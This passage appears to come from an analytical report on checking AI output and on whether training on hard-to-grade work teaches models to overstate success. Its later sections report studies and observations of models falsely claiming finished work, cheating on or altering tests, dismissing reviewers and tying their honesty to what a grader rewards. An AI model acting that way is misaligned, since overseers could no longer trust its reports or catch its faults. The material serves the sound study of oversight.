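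Choosing the specification is now the harder part of verifying software, according to Tolmach and Klaus (2026) in *The proof is in the spec*. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who had a model formalise some of the company's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real, but point out that finding bugs this way doesn't establish that the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in specifications needing expert attention, but their argument holds regardless. If one model writes the code, the specification and the proof, it can prove something easy and report the software as "verified". The proof checker would accept the proof because it is valid, so a person would have to read the specification to notice the problem, though that is less work than reading the code.

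### When the reference answer is wrong

A reviewer with a reference answer can still misjudge an output. Chandra and colleagues at first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved correctly. When they went back to the physicists who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. The corrected solution matched Astra's in every case. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

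A larger audit suggests that this is common, at least in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had specialists examine questions from six benchmarks that models appeared to get wrong. In the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, the model was wrong in only 4 of the 152 audited cases. In the other 148, the question or its reference solution was faulty, or the grading program had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference solution was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

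Questions written by experts had problems too. Ansari and colleagues removed 86 of the 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test, because they were faulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the original set and 78.7% on the remaining questions. They also kept 49 of the 50 questions in a condensed matter benchmark but had to repair 29 of them.

These audits measure false alarms much better than missed errors, because on four of the six benchmarks the specialists reviewed only questions where the model had failed every attempt. If a reference answer was wrong and the model gave the same wrong answer, the model scored a point and nobody reviewed the question.

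Wrong reference answers lower the detection rate by letting some bad outputs through. False alarms also lower it, because reviewers learn that a failed check usually means nothing, much as hospital staff may learn to ignore sepsis alarms. As models become more capable than the people who write the reference answers, a disagreement with the reference becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Someone then has to work out whether the model or the reference is wrong, and that can take more effort than the original check.

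### A report that nobody checked

In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a 237-page report that it was paying the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to write. The report reviewed the computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. The book did not exist, and Rudge alerted the press.

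The department published a corrected version in October. It dropped 14 of the original 141 references and an invented quotation from a court judgment, and it disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. The Associated Press reported that Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

This may have been a capability failure, since it is unclear whether the model could have avoided inventing the references. Either way, the references were very easy to check, because a library catalogue will usually show whether a reference exists. At two minutes each, one person could have looked up all 141 in under five hours. Yet neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors, and an outsider found them after publication.

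The case is a warning against assuming that an error will be caught because it is easy to check. Readers can't easily check a consultant's judgement, so they may take tidy references as a sign of careful work. If nobody had spent five hours looking up the references, there was less reason to believe that anybody had carefully checked the analysis in the rest of the report.

### When a rational reviewer stops checking

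Carelessness is one explanation for a missed check, but a careful person can also decide that checking isn't worth it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model that decision. A worker either does a task by hand or gives it to an AI system, and then chooses how much effort s, from 0 to 1, to spend checking the result. The chance of catching an error is

1 − e^(−αs)

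Here α is the worker's reliability as a reviewer. With no effort, she catches nothing. Each additional bit of effort helps less than the last, because she catches the obvious errors first. If she finds an error, she redoes the task herself.

Let p be the chance that the AI gets the task right and w the chance that the worker would. V is how much better off the worker is when the task succeeds than when it fails, and M is what it costs her to do the task by hand. If a unit of checking effort costs 1, her net gain from checking is

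(1 − p)(Vw − M)(1 − e^(−αs)) − s

The first bit of effort brings in benefits at a rate of α(1 − p)(Vw − M) and costs 1. She therefore does no checking at all if

α(1 − p)(Vw − M) ≤ 1

Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with p = 0.65, w = 0.75 and V = 14. For a worker of middling speed, M = 2.5. Then (1 − p)(Vw − M) is 0.35 × 8 = 2.8, and checking is worthwhile only if α is above 1/2.8, or about 0.36. The table compares a worker just below that threshold with one well above it. (Huang and colleagues' own plots use a slightly different detection curve with the same general shape.)

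| | α = 0.3 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the worker would catch with full effort | 26% | 86% |
| Effort she chooses | 0 | 0.86 |
| Errors she catches | 0% | 82% |
| Tasks that end in success | 65% | 87% |

Either worker would succeed 75% of the time doing the task by hand. The weaker reviewer delegates anyway, because she saves 2.5 in effort and loses only 1.4 on average from the extra failures. Delegating is the right choice for her own interests, but it may well leave her employer worse off. Huang and colleagues call this rational over-delegation.

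A better AI system may not reduce the share of tasks with uncaught errors, because the reviewer may check less. If p rises from 0.65 to 0.9, the strong reviewer cuts her effort and catches 38% of AI errors instead of 82%, so 6.25% of all tasks still have an uncaught error after her review. The drop in checking exactly cancels the improvement in the AI because of the particular curve and the constant cost of effort, but the general tendency to check less as errors become rarer does not depend on those assumptions. Once p passes about 0.94, she stops checking altogether.

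Her decision depends on her estimate of p, and faults that look like success would make her too optimistic. If the AI is right 65% of the time but she thinks it is right 95% of the time, even the strong reviewer stops checking and 35% of tasks go out with errors. Low personal stakes also discourage checking. Halving V raises the threshold for α from 0.36 to 1.04, so an adviser who will have changed jobs before the rent figures arrive needs to be a much better reviewer before checking is worthwhile. In the model, rewarding checks that a manager can observe increases the range of workers who check.

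Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate α from real data, using a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. They counted a case as correct only if the diagnosis matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician was right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's output, while the AI alone was right in 36.8%. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI. From these figures they infer that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors, which gives α = 0.108.

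That estimate is fragile because the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is one case out of 38. A single different diagnosis could have doubled the detection rate or reduced it to zero. The model also implies that this clinician should not have used the AI at all. Huang and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration of the method, not a test of the model.

The model gives each worker a single α for all kinds of error. In practice, the adviser might have a high α for arithmetic slips and a very low one for missing evidence. She could then check carefully, catch plenty of slips, and conclude that her checking works.

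### Automation bias

People also accept automated suggestions when checking them would take almost no effort. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
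|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had to look at the image anyway, so saving effort is a poor explanation for results like these. Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

A randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI found a smaller effect with a language model (Qazi et al., 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). Doctors who received sound advice from the model scored 84.9% on six cases, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six scored 73.3%. The trial was small and used written cases, but the result agrees with earlier work on automation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under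 Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises a review which found that experts also follow incorrect automated advice, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

Reviewers may also get worse at checking over time. Before hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without AI. Gan and Gan regard this as the closest available evidence on how routine automation affects unaided checking, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' effort could also have contributed to the drop.

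The right remedy depends on which of these problems a reviewer has. A worker who finds checking unrewarding will respond to better rewards or easier checks, and one who has lost the skill needs practice. Changing the order of work may reduce automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Bucinca et al., 2021) found that people followed bad advice less often when the design forced them to think first, for example by making them decide before seeing the AI's answer. They also gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

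### Measuring detection with planted errors

Most organisations don't know their detection rate, because the errors that reviewers miss leave no record until they cause trouble. Organisations can estimate the rate by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Software engineers have long tested their test suites by inserting faults into programs, and nuclear reactor operators have to practise on simulated emergencies.

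Gan and Gan describe how to test people who check AI output. The organisation decides which kind of error it cares about. It then takes cases that the reviewers have not seen and that independent experts have confirmed are sound, inserts that error into some of them, and records what the reviewers flag. The department could remove half the evidence from 100 good memos, mix these with 100 intact ones and see how many its advisers send back. It would have to keep the altered memos from reaching the minister.

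The intact memos are essential, because an adviser who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Gan and Gan combine the two results in a standard measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"), which is separate from the detection rate d:

d′ = z(share of bad cases flagged) − z(share of good cases flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. In the example, reviewers working alone catch 50.0% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of good work, so d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. With an automated checker, they catch 91.1% of errors at the same false-alarm rate, and d′ rises to 2.99. Both detection figures are illustrative outputs of a simulation, not measurements from a real organisation.

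d′ measures how well reviewers distinguish good work from bad, regardless of how readily they flag work. If the reviewers without a checker became more suspicious and wrongly flagged 20% of good work, they would catch 78.9% of errors, but their d′ would stay the same. An organisation that reports only the share of errors caught can therefore improve its figure just by sending more work back.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of d′. With 100 bad and 100 good cases, the standard error is about 0.25. For the reviewers who catch 50% of errors, that means a 95% range of roughly 31% to 69% for the catch rate, if the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. Adding 300 good cases would reduce the standard error to 0.16. A test of this size can distinguish a poor reviewer from an excellent one but can't reliably detect a slight decline from one month to the next.

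Planting errors measures how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors planted. If the department inserts only spelling mistakes and wrong totals, a good score isn't evidence that reviewers would notice missing evaluations. For misalignment, convincing faults are worth planting, like the experiment that still ran successfully with a component replaced by zeros. Reviewers who know that a test is under way may also look harder than usual, so the measured detection rate could be higher than the usual one.

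### AI reviewers

Checking takes much less effort with an AI reviewer, which removes the main reason a rational worker stops checking. The reviewer can look up all 141 references in every report, a task that would bore a person. It can also be good at finding errors. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) trained a model to criticise code and tested it on bugs that people had deliberately inserted. The model caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of a person and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

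The benefit depends on whether the AI reviewer misses different errors from everyone else. Suppose the adviser catches 50% of errors and a reviewing model catches 80%. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% and catch 90%. If she also misses every error that the model misses, together they catch 80%, the same as the model alone.

AI systems tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, random wrong answers would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If a second model also fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, then at 60% agreement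 it would repeat 30% of the first model's errors, and comparing the two models' answers would not reveal them. The models in the study are now old, so the exact agreement rate may have changed.

Shared sources cause the same problem. Gan and Gan give the example of a human reviewer and a second model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Similar dispositions could cause it too. If the model that wrote the memo tends to skip awkward parts of a job, a copy of it may skip awkward parts of the review. This last possibility is inferred from how the models behave as workers, and planted-error tests would be a good way to test it.

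The same tests can show how much an AI reviewer adds. If the reviewer and the people contribute independent evidence, the squares of their d′ scores add up. In Gan and Gan's example, the squared scores are 2.71 for people alone and 6.25 for the checker alone, for a total of 8.96, which corresponds to the 91.1% detection rate. Suppose a real test found that people using the checker caught only 80% of errors at the same rate of false alarms. Their squared score would be 6.2, about the same as the checker's alone. Either their evidence overlaps with the checker's or they are deferring to it, but the total alone cannot show which.

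Organisations that rely on a good AI checker may also let human skill lapse. While the checker works, extra skill prevents few errors, so an organisation that minimises its expected costs will pay for less practice. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations with checkers of different quality.

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
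| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

In these simulations too, the organisation with the best checker does best in normal times and worst when the checker fails, though its expected cost is still the lowest overall. The checker can also fail without an obvious outage, if the work drifts into areas it handles badly, and then nobody knows to start retraining. An organisation that needs people to catch, say, half of all errors during any failure has to make that a separate requirement and pay for the practice they need.

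Retraining reviewers after the failure is too late to help with the first decisions. If reviewers lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, the organisation needs to start with about 1.37 times the skill it requires (1/0.9³), unless help is already on the way.

Some automated checks don't share the weaknesses of language models. A proof checker is a short program that applies fixed rules, so it can't have learned the same errors as the model that wrote the proof. A library catalogue is also unaffected by whatever led a model to invent a book. An AI reviewer is therefore more useful if it has to find each reference in the catalogue, or quote the passage in each of the eleven evaluations that supports the memo, than if it only reads the memo and gives an opinion. The adviser can also check the reviewer's answers herself in a few minutes.

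## Whether models misbehave more on work that is hard to grade

Developers also face the adviser's checking problem when they train the model. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person, a set of tests or another model) scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader can't tell a sound memo from one that only looks sound, it will give both the same score, and the model may learn to produce whichever is easier.

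If this grading hypothesis is right, work that is hard to check has a high share of misaligned runs (q) as well as a low detection rate (d). Suppose 5% of runs are misaligned everywhere, and the software company catches 90% of them while the department catches 30%. Then 0.5% of the company's runs are misaligned and undetected, compared with 3.5% of the department's, which is seven times as many. If poor grading has also raised q to 15% for policy memos, the department's figure is 10.5%, or 21 times the company's.

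### From a grading mistake to a habit

The process starts with a grader that misses errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a very small example. A model has to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table of rules, and write out all twelve. The grader checks only the last pair, so an answer can earn full marks even if the other ten digits are wrong. Random guessing would get the last pair right one time in four and all twelve digits right one time in 4,096.

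Graders of real work sometimes look at the wrong things. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five language models as judges of whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. The judges gave higher marks to runs in which the agent confidently announced success, whether or not the booking or refund existed in the database. Even with the full task specification, their best AUC at telling false successes from real ones was 0.65, where guessing would score 0.5. The study did not use these judges to train a model, but a developer who used similar ones as graders in training would be rewarding confident announcements.

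The next step is from the grader's mistake to the model's habit. Suppose a model can either work honestly, which earns the reward with probability a, or dress up incomplete work, which earns it with probability f. If it currently dresses up a share x of its attempts, the simplest kind of reinforcement learning pushes it towards doing so more often with a force proportional to

x(1 − x)(f − a)

Real training involves many behaviours at once, but this sketch shows what the hypothesis requires. The model must at least occasionally try to make its work look better than it is (x above zero), and this must be rewarded more than honest work (f above a). For a manageable bug with good tests, a might be 0.8 and f 0.05, so training discourages faking. If a grader reads only the finished memo, f could easily exceed a, because disclosing the omission of seven evaluations makes a memo look worse than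 leaving them out silently.

Developers can check during training whether a model is exploiting its grader by comparing the grader's scores with those of a stricter one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which the training grader and a panel of three stronger models score the same answers against the same list of criteria. The panel counts a criterion as met only if all three models agree. If the training score rises faster than the panel's, the model is learning to exploit the training grader. The comparison can't reveal faults in the list of criteria, because both graders use it.

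Finally, the habit has to carry over from training to use. The adviser's department doesn't score the model's work, but her request may resemble training tasks on which the model earned rewards for work that looked finished. The model could carry over a narrow habit, such as skipping parts when the omission is hard to notice, or a more general tendency to work out what a grader would reward and do that.

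### Greenblatt's observations

In an April 2026 Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes model behaviour in actual use that fits this account. He worked mainly with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often leaving them to run for a long time on large, loosely specified projects. They regularly stopped before finishing, then presented the work as complete, with long lists of achievements and sometimes rows of tick marks. They tended to skip the trickier parts, especially when it wasn't immediately apparent whether those parts had been done.

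He gives several examples of problems the models did not mention. One model ran a script to set up new computers, saw it fail, and reported the job as done. Another built a set of test questions that contained part of their own answers, and showed him a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the flaw. When he asked whether there were any issues, it named the flaw at once. A model that had claimed to be finished would usually admit it wasn't if he asked whether it had completed the full instructions.

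Greenblatt found it hard to keep the model from stopping early. He gave it a checklist and had a second model review its work, but the first model dismissed the reviewer's objections by citing time constraints that didn't exist. He then blocked the model from stopping until it confirmed in writing that it had worked through the whole checklist, and it sometimes wrote this when it hadn't. On some kinds of very hard tasks without a clean automatic score, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, and its write-ups often partly misled the models reviewing them.

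He suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. He guesses that a model got more reward for skipping a part where it might visibly fail, without mentioning the omission, than for attempting that part. But he also noticed that Opus 4.5 often finished just before it ran out of context, the amount of text a model can work with at once. It may have learned that long attempts get cut off or penalised. Opus 4.6 has five times the context and left tasks badly incomplete much less often, which he attributes mostly to the larger context. That part of the problem would depend on how long a task is rather than how hard it is to check.

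Greenblatt gives about a 70% chance that by April 2027 this behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts assume tasks as hard for the models of that time as his tasks were for the models he used, so better performance on his old projects wouldn't show that either had come true. He thinks similar misalignment is very likely to persist on work where human experts often disagree and checking is hardly easier than doing the work. The conclusion of the housing memo is work of that kind.

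These are one person's impressions and what he has heard from others, and he didn't count how often most of the faults occurred. He says his use is unusual and probably makes the faults more common, or at least easier to see, than close supervision of ordinary programming would. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells less. His tasks were large, difficult and hard to check all at once, so we can't tell from his experience which of these matters.

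### Experiments that change the grader

A model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader behave identically as long as both reward the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a harmless coding style, such as double quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how an AI system behaves. If R is the share of programs written in the first style, the measure is

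R(grader prefers it) − R(leadership prefers it)

A model that ignores both parties scores about zero, and a positive score means that the grader has more influence.

The tests covered four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the grader's influence grew between the first stage and the last. The growth was clear on two of the four main evaluations and smaller or uncertain on the other two. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the result changed much less.

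In a second experiment, honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular editing tool, and then needed the tool to complete its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

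The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Training had made the model's honesty depend much more on the grader. It had not simply made the model less honest, since the later model kept its promise more often than the earlier one when it believed that the grader valued honesty. A developer who tests such a model where it expects honesty to be rewarded could get a very reassuring result.

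This is good evidence that training can make a model follow its grader, although it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The extra training on invented documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not compare easy-to-grade work with hard-to-grade work, so their result supports only one step of the hypothesis.

An earlier experiment did vary the quality of the grader. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about a long passage and to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. For the programs, the reward imitated a hurried reviewer by giving full marks to anything that passed the two simplest tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The table shows the share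 of wrong outputs they accepted as right.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. After training, some wrong programs passed every test reviewers thought to write, and they were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded full correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. Only the grader had changed, so this is the most direct test of the hypothesis among these experiments.

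The passage experiments had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the passage. The model answering the questions received only a shortened version, which lacked the necessary information in about 86–88% of cases. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could mainly learn to be persuasive. The programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

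Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the passage experiments with full passages, a newer model and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting its reward. When they put the shortened passages back, accuracy stayed close to chance but the exploitation did not return, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the tests with human judges or repair the other two experiments.

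The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. They may be better evidence of what happens when graders lack the source material. Someone who scores policy memos without reading the eleven evaluations is in much the same position as a reward model that was not given the passage.

### Overstated success in different kinds of work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured overstated success on tasks quite like the adviser's. They asked agents to review every file in a collection, for example to vet a set of mathematical proofs or audit the security of a billing service. The files fitted within each model's context, nothing was broken, and the instructions put no pressure on the agent to cheat. A program then used the log of each run to work out which files the agent had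 opened. A single distinctive line was enough for a file to count. These are the results for 1,140 runs by twelve models:

| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 32.1% |
| It missed files and said so | 13.3% |
| It missed files and didn't mention it | 18.7% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% |

Over half of the runs ended in a misleading report. Eleven of the twelve models opened every file at least some of the time, which suggests that most of these faults did not come from a lack of capability. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

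These figures show that q can be high on work well within a model's abilities. They don't show whether q rises as work becomes harder to check, because all five tasks were reviews of the same general kind. The tasks were also easier to check with the agent's log. A program with the log could tell almost immediately which files the agent had skipped, while someone with only the final report couldn't easily do so. The adviser might learn more from a list of the documents her model opened than from rereading the memo.

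Advani compared kinds of work by examining 9,876 runs in which agents handled simulated customer-service requests and counting how often an agent that had failed said it had succeeded.

| Type of request | Runs that failed | Failures reported as success | False successes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 22% | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 22% | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 11% | 3% | 0.4% |

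False success was far rarer in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check independently whether a repair had worked and tell the agent if the fault remained. Independent checking may discourage agents from overstating their success. But the customer's feedback could also explain the difference, since it would correct an honest mistake just as well as a misleading claim. Telecom was also the only area where the customer could check independently, and it may differ from the others in further ways.

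### Cheating on work with automatic tests

Automatic tests are not enough to prevent models from misbehaving on programming tasks. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a paper on when training teaches models to bluff, notes that coding agents often exploit the tests when the task is impossible. Greenblatt cites a cheating rate of about 20% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on impossible tasks, even with clear instructions not to cheat. Højmark and colleagues describe METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the tests it would face. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

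An automatic test is still a proxy for the real goal, even if it is cheap to run and consistent. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, rates several kinds of work by how far the check is from the real goal. The gap is small for maths problems with an exact answer and large for web searches, where a program can count the sources an answer cites or measure what the search cost, but neither shows whether the search was any good. The guide suggests using the size of the gap to predict how much cheating to expect. This is more useful than asking only whether a program can do the checking, although the ratings appear to rest on experience rather than measured rates of cheating.

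Comparing f and a helps explain why models cheat on impossible tasks. Honest work can't pass, so a is zero, and even a slim chance of fooling the tests makes faking more rewarding on average. The same incentive exists, though it is weaker, when a task is possible but very hard. Letting the model edit the tests can also bring f close to 1, even if the tests are excellent and the task hasn't changed.

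Habits that a model learns from automatic tests may spread to other work. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, where they learned to pass by altering the test files. In one, the grader's influence on the choice of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents didn't mention altering tests, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than that behavior. If this extends beyond programming, the quality of the adviser's memos could depend partly on how carefully the developer protected its software tests, which classifying her task alone would not reveal.

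Reviewers can detect cheating on tests by comparing the test files before and after the model's work, or by keeping some tests where the model can't reach them. Greenblatt observes that even slight scrutiny exposes the blatant cheating he sees today. A company could therefore have a high q on programming work and still catch most of the faults, provided that someone checks more than whether the tests pass.

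### The "hot mess" account

A rival view is that models fail on difficult work mainly because they become erratic. It builds on a finding by Hägele and colleagues that variance makes up a larger share of a model's error when the model reasons for longer. They call this share error-incoherence. Because models also tend to reason for longer on harder questions, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, sampling at least 30 attempts at most questions. The longer attempts were about as accurate but less consistent with one another. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and more erratically on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

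Critics mainly questioned what the ratio can show. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that variance can make up a high share of a model's error even when the total error is very small. Suppose a small model's error is 0.10, half of it variance, and a larger model's is 0.04, of which 0.03 is variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 75%, although the larger model has less bias and less variance. RobertM also argues that most of the experiments found that consistency stayed the same or improved with size. In a reply, the researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing word for agreement between repeated attempts, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

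Two other critiques question the explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. The scatter would then come from the questions and would be weak evidence about the models. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

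For policy memos, the choice of tasks matters more than any of these objections. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with a known target to measure bias, and they did not think the training goals for these tasks were badly specified. They worry that where goals are badly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve, and they recommend relatively more research on reward hacking, the exploitation of flawed rewards. Their results don't contradict the grading hypothesis, because it is about work they largely left out.

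The two accounts call for different checks. Suppose 30% of memos leave out important evidence. If this happens independently each time, a second memo will include the evidence in 70% of the cases where the first left it out. If the model leaves out the same evidence every time, a second memo will only make the adviser more confident in a mistake. She then needs a check the model wasn't trained to pass, such as reading the log of documents it opened. Asking the model directly what it skipped also worked well for Greenblatt, though this might stop working if developers began to reward reassuring answers.

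A fault can appear in only some runs and yet, whenever it appears, make the work look more successful than it was. In the file-review tasks run by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 5 opened every file in 39 of 100 runs, admitted to gaps in 25 and falsely claimed a complete review in 36. Some of that variation is between the five tasks, but a second attempt at the same task could plausibly turn out differently. All 36 false claims, however, overstated how complete the work was.

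### Separating difficulty from verifiability

Greenblatt's worst cases were both hard to do and hard to check, as policy memos are. But the two properties can come apart.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to do** | Putting a list of names in alphabetical order | Reading every file in a folder, when the reviewer sees only the report |
| **Hard to do** | Finding the factors of a very large number | Judging whether a housing subsidy is worth its cost |

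The file reviews show that overstatement can be common even when the work is not very difficult, and the impossible programming tasks show that models can cheat even when their work is checked automatically. The two rates are not directly comparable because the models, the tasks and the definitions of misbehaviour all differ.

The apparent effect of difficulty also depends on the denominator. Advani found that false success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after very little exploration. This is not necessarily evidence against difficulty as the cause, because his rate is a share of failures and models fail more often on hard tasks. Suppose agents fail 5% of easy tasks and misreport 60% of those failures, while they fail 40% of hard tasks and misreport 30%. Misreporting then affects 3% of easy runs and 12% of hard ones. The share of failures is more informative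 about how a model behaves once it has failed, but expected loss depends on q, the share of all runs.

An experiment could separate the two causes by training four copies of one model. It could build on the digit-replacement task in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, with six digits as the easy version and perhaps sixty as the hard one. Two copies would train on each version, one with a grader that checks the whole answer and one with a grader that checks only the last pair. The researchers would then give all four copies the same new tasks, such as file reviews of varying difficulty, and use complete records to count false claims of success. They would also need to confirm that each copy could do the work when it had good reason to, so that they don't count capability failures as misalignment.

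If weak grading is the cause, both copies with the careless grader should make more false claims, whereas if difficulty is the cause, the increase should appear in both copies that trained on sixty digits. The comparison of f and a predicts that the copy with a careless grader and sixty digits will make the most false claims, because a careless grader raises the reward for faking and a difficult task lowers the reward for honest work. To distinguish a 10% rate of false claims from a 20% rate with 80% power, the researchers would need about 200 independent runs per copy.

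## How long it takes before an error shows

When a fault gets past every check, people learn about it only from its consequences. Sales stop within minutes if a model breaks a shop's checkout page, but it takes years to get the rent figures that could show that a memo was wrong to recommend a housing subsidy.

### Why delay counts twice

An undiscovered fault keeps doing harm in the case where it occurred, and the system keeps producing the same fault in new cases. Suppose a system handles 500 requests a day and 2% of the results contain a certain fault, which makes 10 faulty results a day. If someone finds the fault and stops the system after 2 days, it will have produced 20 faulty results, compared with 900 if that takes 90 days.

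The harm grows faster than the number of runs, because the oldest errors have had the most time to do damage. If n is the number of runs per day, q the share that are faulty, h the loss per day from each faulty run and T the number of days until discovery, the accumulated loss is about

n q h T² / 2

| | Found after 2 days | Found after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 20 | 900 |
| Days of harm, added up over all faulty runs | 20 | 40,500 |

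A delay 45 times as long therefore causes 2,025 times as many days of harm. In the formula for expected loss, the number of runs N is now nT and the average τ is T/2, so a longer delay raises both. Alignment researchers account for this by calling work "low-stakes" only if little can go wrong before someone corrects the system.

The calculation assumes that one discovery exposes every faulty run. If someone has to find each one separately, the harm lasts longer. If each faulty run does all its damage at once, as when a system pays the wrong person, the loss grows only in proportion to T.

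An operator who can't shorten the delay can still reduce n. Running 50 requests a day for the first 90 days would produce 90 faulty runs instead of 900 and still give the operator 4,500 outcomes to learn from.

### Late, noisy and misdirected feedback

A single number of days hides four different situations.

| What happens to the feedback | Example | What the operator sees meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
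| It comes late | A cancer that screening missed | A healthy patient |
| It is noisy | Rents after a housing subsidy | A change with many possible causes |
| It reaches someone else | A website that exposes private data | A website that seems to work |
| It never comes | A refused loan application | Nothing |

A Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening is a good example of late feedback, although it concerns accuracy, not misalignment. Gommers and colleagues (January 2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on about 106,000 women. Radiologists learn soon after a screening which suspected cancers are real. The cancers they missed come to light only later, when doctors diagnose a woman before her next screening. These are called interval cancers, and the share of cancers that screening catches depends on them:

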